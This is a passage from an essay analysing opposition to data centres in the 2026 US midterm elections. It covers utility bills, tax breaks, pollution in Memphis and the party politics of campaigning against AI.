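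The evidence for Lundry's view is better. When a utility builds power plants and lines for a large new customer, it can pass some of the cost on to its other customers, and households notice. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996. Texas voters were also angry about tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an organiser there who said rural residents resented officials for closing schools while "giving billions to data centers".

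Mahoney traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and places it in a much longer struggle over who has to live next to heavy industry. People can object on these grounds without having an opinion about AI. A useful poll would ask whether they'd accept an equally large building that stored bank records and used as much water and power, because people who refused that too would not be objecting to AI.

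Supporters of data centres can reasonably argue that most of these problems can be fixed without a ban. States can charge the companies the full cost of their electricity, end the tax breaks and enforce pollution limits. Those measures would address the complaint Lundry describes, but they would do little for people who oppose the buildings because they fear what AI will do to their jobs or don't want to live beside one.

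The results partly support Regunberg's politics. *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* (Regunberg, 2025) had promoted opposition to AI as a cause for the Democrats, and The Nation (2025) quotes the judgement that it was "electorally compelling". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes how, by August 2026, candidates in both parties were rushing to distance themselves from data-centre projects. A network of groups linked to a super PAC funded by AI investors spent millions on the midterms and achieved little. But Ruddock also warns that one issue rarely decides statewide and national races, and voters had many other issues to consider in 2026.

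Partisan success could also weaken the movement. *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, in The New Republic, supports a moratorium but warns that presenting it as a progressive cause could split local coalitions that include many conservatives. The prominent winners in Ruddock's account are Democrats. Regunberg's bargain depends on whole states, or Congress, holding out together. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses.
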